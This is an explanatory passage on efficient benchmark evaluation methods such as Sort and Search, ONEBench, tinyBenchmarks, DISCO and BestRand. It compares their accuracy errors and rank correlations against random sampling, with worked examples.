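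They also found that accuracy error shrank in proportion to n′^(−0.18) on Lifelong-CIFAR10 and n′^(−0.23) on Lifelong-ImageNet, and described this as very quick convergence. Random sampling converges faster, with error shrinking in proportion to n′^(−0.5). Halving the error takes four times as many images with random sampling, but about 47 times as many at the Lifelong-CIFAR10 rate and 20 times as many at the Lifelong-ImageNet rate. A bias that never goes away, as in the invented case, would produce this kind of slow decline.

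Prabhu and colleagues compared the estimated and true rankings of the 25,250 test models on Lifelong-CIFAR10. The Spearman rank correlation was about 0.5, which they call "consistently high", but it is too low for choosing between models. If the estimated and true accuracies roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.5 means that about two in three pairs of models are in the right order, compared with one in two by guessing.

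The much higher Pearson correlation on the same pool may come from a few very weak models, which stretch the range of accuracies and are easy to tell apart from the rest. Separating them is little evidence that the order is right among thousands of similar models. Many of the networks probably have nearly equal accuracies, so any method with a small budget would misorder some of them. Prabhu and colleagues do not report a plain average over the same images, which would have shown how much of the problem comes from the cut-off.

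The difference in accuracy between two models can be measured more precisely when both run on the same images than when each runs on a separate sample. The ImageNet classifiers that Mania and colleagues compared were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, on average. If two equally accurate models differ on the other 15% of a 2,048-image sample, the standard error of their measured difference is √(0.15 / 2,048), or about 0.9 percentage points. A 3-point gap would then be convincing evidence that one model is better, but a half-point gap would be very weak evidence.

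### Where the remaining error comes from

To find out why the example-level error levels off, Prabhu and colleagues split it into two parts. The "aleatoric" part is the error that remains when the search uses a model's results on the whole pool to find the best possible cut-off. The "epistemic" part is the share of images on which the prediction from a small sample differs from the prediction with that best cut-off.

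In the invented case, the error from the ranking is 0.18. If a small sample put the cut-off at 55% of the pool instead of 60%, the two predictions would differ on 5% of the images, so the sampling error would be 0.05. The total error would be 0.22, slightly less than the sum of these two errors, because the model fails on a tenth of those images and moving the cut-off corrects the predictions for them.

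On both pools, the sampling error fell to almost zero within 100 to 1,000 images, and nearly all the remaining error came from the ranking. Prabhu and colleagues conclude that further work should go beyond a single order of difficulty, since better ways of picking images would reduce the error very little. The evidence supports this for example-level error, but the plain average already avoids the problem when estimating accuracy.

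"Aleatoric" usually describes chance that no amount of knowledge can remove. The error here is irreducible only if the ranking and the single cut-off stay the same. Increasing the number of ranking models from 10 to 50 lowered it by 2 points. A method that gave each image a probability of success could also represent the invented model much better than a run of 1s followed by a run of 0s.

### Does one ranking suit every model?

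A single ranking would work badly if models fell into groups that found different images difficult. To look for such groups, Prabhu and colleagues calculated the correlation between the results of every pair of the 167 ImageNet models on all 1,986,310 images. Every correlation was positive, and they saw no groups of models that agreed with one another but not with the rest. The weakest models had correlations near zero. The best models agreed slightly more with one another, but Prabhu and colleagues point out that very accurate models share many right answers by chance. They conclude that one ranking is justified but noisy.

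Positive correlations are weak evidence that images have the same order of difficulty for different models. The pool mixes clear photographs with badly corrupted ones, and almost any working classifier does better on the clear ones. That alone would produce positive correlations, even between a model that does worse on sketches than on foggy photographs and one that does the reverse.

The models are also less varied than the paper suggests. Prabhu and colleagues call them "extremely distinct", but 40 of the 167 have names that begin with "resnet50", a widely used network design, and another 24 belong to the EfficientNet family. None is a vision transformer, a newer design that many recent image models use. Judging by their names, several of the ResNet-50 variants were trained on images with one kind of damage, such as fog, blur or noise. These would be good test cases, because a model trained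 on foggy images should find them easier than the ranking predicts. The paper gives only average errors, so it does not show whether the method did worse on these variants.

Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other tasks, such as image captioning, where cliques could appear. They suggest giving different groups of models their own rankings, or making no predictions for models that do not fit the ranking.

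### Checks before relying on an estimate

- **Hold back the newest models.** Run a few of them on the whole pool, leave them out of the ranking, and compare their estimates with their true results. A random split would hide the problems that come with stronger models.
- **Count the mistakes on the tested images.** The share that falls on the wrong side of the cut-off is a good estimate of the example-level error when the budget is in the thousands. If it is much higher for a new model than for earlier ones, the ranking does not suit that model.
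- **Compare with a constant guess.** Predictions for single images are of little use if "always right" or "always wrong" does nearly as well.
- **Use the plain average for accuracy.** If it differs from the cut-off estimate by more than about two standard errors, the cut-off is probably biased.
- **Look at each source of images separately.** An overall error of 0.15 could hide a much larger one on sketches or corrupted photographs.
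- **Include the ranking models in the cost.** If only a few new models will ever need testing, a random sample may be cheaper overall.

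## Using the idea on language and multimodal models

A full test run can take far more computing time for a language model than for an image classifier. Zhang and colleagues cite a figure of 4,200 hours of graphics-processor time for one run of HELM, Stanford University's collection of language tests, on a model with 176 billion parameters. A full run on Lifelong-ImageNet averages 5.7 hours.

To use Sort and Search on language and multimodal models, a tester would need results on every question from a few dozen earlier models, with each answer marked right or wrong. Prabhu and colleagues expect the method to work on these models because it requires only a table of right and wrong answers, and they suggest ways to build one. Multiple-choice questions can be used directly, since an answer counts as right if it matches the key exactly or nearly so. Graded scores, such as BLEU, which measures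 a translation's overlap with a reference translation, need a pass mark to separate right from wrong. When one example has many answers, such as a label for every pixel of a picture, each answer gets its own entry in the table. The 2024 paper did not test any of these adaptations.

Multiple-choice questions allow lucky guesses, which ImageNet's thousand classes mostly prevent. A model that knows the easiest 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest has an accuracy of 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%. As in the earlier example of a biased cut-off, the estimate settles at 60%, 10 points too low.

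Language benchmarks also mix subjects, so a model trained heavily on medicine may find different questions easy than other models do, but Sort puts all questions in a single order of difficulty. Public leaderboards often test different models on different questions, so the number of right answers to a question depends on which models were tested on it as well as how hard it is.

### ONEBench: combining rankings

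*ONEBench to Test Them All* (Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2025) applies the growing pool to language and multimodal models but replaces Sort and Search with a different method. This method ranks models, but does not estimate their accuracy or predict their results on single questions. It also does not order questions by difficulty or use a cut-off. Four of the six Sort and Search authors worked on the paper, with two new lead authors.

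The language pool draws on HELM, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, and people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. The multimodal pool, for models that take both pictures and text, draws on VHELM and LMMs-Eval. A user can type a subject such as "immunology", and the system finds matching questions by their labels and by similarity of meaning. It then ranks the models on only those questions.

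Those questions may be scored in different ways, so ONEBench converts the scores on each question into a ranking of the models that answered it. If models A and B get a question right and C gets it wrong, A and B tie above C. If their translations score 0.42, 0.40 and 0.31, the ranking is A, B, C.

The Plackett–Luce model combines these rankings. It gives each model a positive strength γ and treats a ranking as a series of draws, in which each remaining model's chance of coming next is its share of the remaining strength. For m models ranked in the order 1, 2, …, m, the probability is

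P = ∏ γₖ / (γₖ + γₖ₊₁ + … + γₘ), multiplied over k = 1, …, m − 1.

With strengths of 5, 3 and 2 for A, B and C, the order A, B, C has probability 5/10 × 3/5 = 0.30, and the reverse order has probability 2/10 × 3/8 = 0.075. In practice the strengths are unknown, so ONEBench looks for the values that make the observed rankings most probable. Multiplying every strength by the same number doesn't change these probabilities, so ONEBench fixes the scale with a baseline model, such as one that answers at random.

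This approach can handle missing data. Suppose model A beats model B on five of every eight questions in one leaderboard, and B beats model C on three of every five in another. The ratios 5:3 and 3:2 give strengths of 5, 3 and 2, although A and C never answered the same question. These strengths predict that A would beat C on 5/7 of questions, or 71%. The calculation fails if no chain of shared questions links two groups of models.

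Ghosh and colleagues compared their rankings with the original leaderboards using Kendall's rank correlation, τ. If there are no ties, the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings is (1 + τ)/2.

| Leaderboard | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.99 | 99.5% |
| HELM | 0.88 | 94% |
| VHELM | 0.80 | 90% |
| LMMs-Eval | 0.64 | 82% |

The agreement remained strong with 95% of the results missing, which would cut the amount of testing to a twentieth. It was much weaker on LMMs-Eval, where nearly one in five pairs of models was in the opposite order.

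Some disagreement is unavoidable because rankings ignore the size of a win. If model A scores 0.6 and model B scores 0.5 on six questions, while B scores 0.9 and A scores 0.1 on four others, A wins six to four, but B's average is 0.66 against A's 0.40. The leaderboard order is also an imperfect reference. To average different kinds of scores, Ghosh and colleagues first rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, a procedure they call "suboptimal" but the only one available for real data.

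They also concede that Plackett–Luce breaks two rules one might want a voting system to follow. One is that if model A ranks above model B in two separate sets of questions, A should still rank above B when the sets are merged. The other is that if the models can be ordered so that, in every pair, most questions favour the higher model, the final ranking should match that order. How best to choose questions that represent a subject is also still an open problem.

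### Choosing fewer questions

Most other work on cutting costs keeps the benchmark fixed and looks for a small set of questions that predicts the full score.

**Anchor Points** describes each question by the probabilities that earlier models gave to its correct answer. It groups questions with similar patterns, tests the new model on one question from each group, and weights each result by the group's size. If three groups hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the questions, and the model correctly answers the questions from the first and third groups only, its estimated accuracy is 70%.

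**tinyBenchmarks** (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) builds on this. It replaced the 14,000 questions of MMLU with 100, and the average error was under 2%. One version uses item response theory, the statistical approach behind Hofmann and colleagues' adaptive test, but lets a model have several abilities instead of one. A model can then be good at law and bad at algebra, which a single order of difficulty rules out. The fitted curves predict the model's chance of success on each question it did not take. For example, if a model gets 70 of 100 chosen questions right and the curves predict 60% on the other 900, the estimate is (70 + 540)/1,000 = 61%. The most elaborate version averages this estimate with the one from grouping.

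**DISCO** (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025) picks the questions on which earlier models disagree most, without grouping the questions. It measures disagreement by taking the highest probability that any model gave each answer option and adding these up. With three models, the sum is 1 if all are certain of the same answer and 3 if each is certain of a different one. The new model answers the 100 questions with the highest sums, and a random forest (a standard prediction method that averages many decision trees) estimates its accuracy from all its output probabilities.

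The test on MMLU used 424 language models, with the oldest 90% as the earlier models and the rest as new ones:

| Method, with 100 questions | Accuracy error (points) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, plain average | 3.45 | 0.916 |
| tinyBenchmarks, best version | 2.08 | 0.927 |
| Random questions, DISCO's predictor | 1.81 | 0.933 |
| DISCO | 1.07 | 0.987 |

More than two thirds of DISCO's gain in accuracy over the plain average came from the predictor, which also works on random questions. The rest came from choosing questions by disagreement, which produced most of the gain in ranking.

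DISCO cuts the computing time for testing a new model on MMLU by 99.3%, not counting about 3,284 processor-hours needed to run the earlier models. Each new model saves about 8.5 processor-hours, so the method saves time overall only after roughly 390 new models, unless a public leaderboard already has the earlier models' data. DISCO also needs many earlier models. With 30, its rank correlation fell to 0.844, below that of the plain average.

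Rubinstein and colleagues name two further limits of DISCO. It requires probabilities for a fixed list of answers, which rules out translation, summaries and other free writing. It also loses most of its advantage when new models are much stronger than the earlier ones. When the weaker half of the models served as the earlier ones and the top 30% as the new ones, DISCO's rank correlation was 0.892, against 0.874 for randomly chosen questions. They consider such a gap unrealistic, since developers' early versions are often worse than existing models. That assumption is fair for testing during development, but less so for a finished model that beats all earlier ones.

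**Adaptive tests** like that of Hofmann and colleagues are also available in HELM, which added one based on item response theory in 2025. Other sequential methods use a stopping rule, for instance ending the test once the gap between two models is clear. Ling and colleagues point out in their survey that how much testing this avoids depends on the size of the gap, and that comparing models with close scores may take almost the whole benchmark.

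All these methods learn from earlier models, and most need those models to have answered the same questions. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) relaxes that requirement by using numerical summaries of models' responses to compare models that answered different questions.

### The challenge from random sampling

Zhang and colleagues ran their eleven methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models for each. They first split the models at random, so that the new ones resembled the old. Then they built the predictors from the weaker half and tested them on the top 30%. These are the average accuracy errors, in points, with 50 questions:

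| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random questions, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| tinyBenchmarks, most elaborate version | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression learns from earlier models how results on the 50 questions relate to the full score. When the new models were similar to the earlier ones, it beat most of the more complicated methods, so choosing the questions carefully mattered less than having a good predictor. On stronger models, its error grew almost fivefold. The plain average does not use earlier models, so it did as well on stronger models as on similar ones.

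Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) was the only method to beat the plain average on stronger models, doing so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. It predicts the new model's answers from those of earlier models, but uses the predictions only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample. For example, suppose the model gets 60% of the sampled questions right, and its predicted score was 66% on those questions and 62% on the rest of a large benchmark. The sample appears 4 points easier than the rest, so AIPW lowers the estimate to 56%. Even if the predictions are useless, the estimate still approaches the true score as the sample grows.

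The gain from AIPW is small, and there is almost none on stronger models with 200 questions. On stronger models, 100 random questions gave an error of 3.1 points, lower than any method achieved with 50 questions. Zhang and colleagues say that doubling the random sample also works better on similar models, but in their own averages the error for those models was 3.3 points with 100 random questions and 2.7 with 50 questions and the best predictor.

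*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 70 benchmarks and introduced BestRand, a way of avoiding unlucky samples. The figures below are mean accuracy errors in points, averaged over samples of 2% to 50% of each benchmark.

| Method | 44 text benchmarks | 16 multimodal | 10 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor Points | 6.52 | 6.53 | 8.26 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.65 | 3.40 | 6.27 |
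| Random questions | 3.47 | 3.24 | 6.14 |
| BestRand | 2.92 | 2.87 | 5.43 |

In the BestRand comparison, tinyBenchmarks did slightly worse than random sampling, whereas in DISCO's test it did clearly better. The number of earlier models probably explains much of the difference, since the BestRand comparison used only five and DISCO's used 382. BestRand's advantage also shrinks as more earlier models become available, and with hundreds or thousands it was only about as good as the best alternatives.

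Random samples usually work well but are occasionally far off, and a bad sample tends to be wrong for every model at once. If it happens to contain too many easy questions, similar models all score too high on it. Ling and colleagues measure the typical size of this shared error, averaged over M models, as

s = c σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

Here σ is the spread of a model's results across questions, ρ is the average correlation between two models' results, and c is about 1/√k for a sample of k questions from a large benchmark. For 100 models that each get about 70% of questions right, σ is 0.46. With a sample of 100 questions, if the models' results were unrelated, their errors would mostly cancel, leaving a shared error of about 0.5 points. With a correlation of 0.4, the shared error is 2.9 points, and adding more models hardly reduces it.

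An error that lifts every score equally leaves the order of the models unchanged, so comparisons on the same questions stay reliable.

BestRand uses a few earlier models to detect unrepresentative samples. For a sample of 100 questions, it runs five models on a random pool of 400, then draws 128 random sets of 100 from that pool. It keeps the set on which the five models' average scores are closest to their averages on the whole pool, and tests new models only on that set. When the five models were weaker than the test models, BestRand's error was 1.74 points, compared with 2.02 for random questions and 2.46 for tinyBenchmarks.

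### Did any of these studies test Sort and Search?

Only the DISCO study, by Rubinstein and colleagues, compared Sort and Search with a newer method, and it did so only on images. It used 400 ImageNet classifiers, held out the newest 12% as test models, and estimated their accuracy from 100 images. Sort and Search had an average error of 2.06 percentage points in accuracy and a rank correlation of 0.838. Averaging results over random images gave a larger error, 3.03 points, and a lower correlation, 0.652. DISCO did best on both measures, with an error of 0.63 points and a correlation of 0.969.

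Sort and Search can be more accurate than a random sample when the budget is small, but it saves only about 116 images, since a random sample of about 216 would reach the same error. With thousands of images, the bias from the cut-off would matter more than random sampling error.

There is also some doubt about which cut-off rule the experiment used. The appendix describes a cut-off at the hardest image the model got right, instead of at the peak of the running total. A single lucky success near the end of the ranking would then push the estimate close to 100%. The average error was 2 points, so the code probably didn't work this way, but someone should repeat the comparison with the original method.

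Sort and Search was not among Zhang and colleagues' eleven methods or in the BestRand comparison. ONEBench compared Plackett–Luce with other ways of combining rankings. Whether Sort and Search works on language or multimodal models is therefore still unknown.

### Which method for which aim

For **overall accuracy**, the sensible default is to average the model's results on a random sample, especially if the model may be stronger than its predecessors. If running five earlier models takes little compute, BestRand makes a bad sample less likely. DISCO is better for multiple-choice tests when answer probabilities are published for hundreds of earlier models and the new model is not far ahead of them.

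Models being ranked should all answer the same questions. Stopping a test early saves the most work when the models' scores are far apart. ONEBench suits a collection of old results with different kinds of scores and many missing results, where a plain average would compare models on different questions. Its users should still check the original scores before choosing between models ranked next to each other.

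The main reason to consider Sort and Search is that it predicts a model's result on each question, which an average cannot do. For a benchmark with many subjects, item response theory that models several abilities is a more natural starting point. Nobody has compared the two on language questions, so a builder would have to test both on models with known results.

The resources needed to evaluate each item matter as much as the tester's aim. If the pool has millions of items that each take few resources to evaluate, the tester can enlarge the random sample, and about 8,000 items reduce the standard error to around half a percentage point. Sort and Search's low memory use is an advantage at this scale if the tester also wants predictions for every item.

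Long agent tasks, in which a model might work for hours on a piece of software, leave much less room for savings. If a benchmark has 50 such tasks and a model completes half of them, a random ten would estimate its score with a standard error of about 14 points. Adaptive selection makes more sense here than on quick questions, because choosing the next task takes little compute compared with running it, but it limits how many tasks can run in parallel. For a benchmark this small, running all 50 tasks is usually worth the money.
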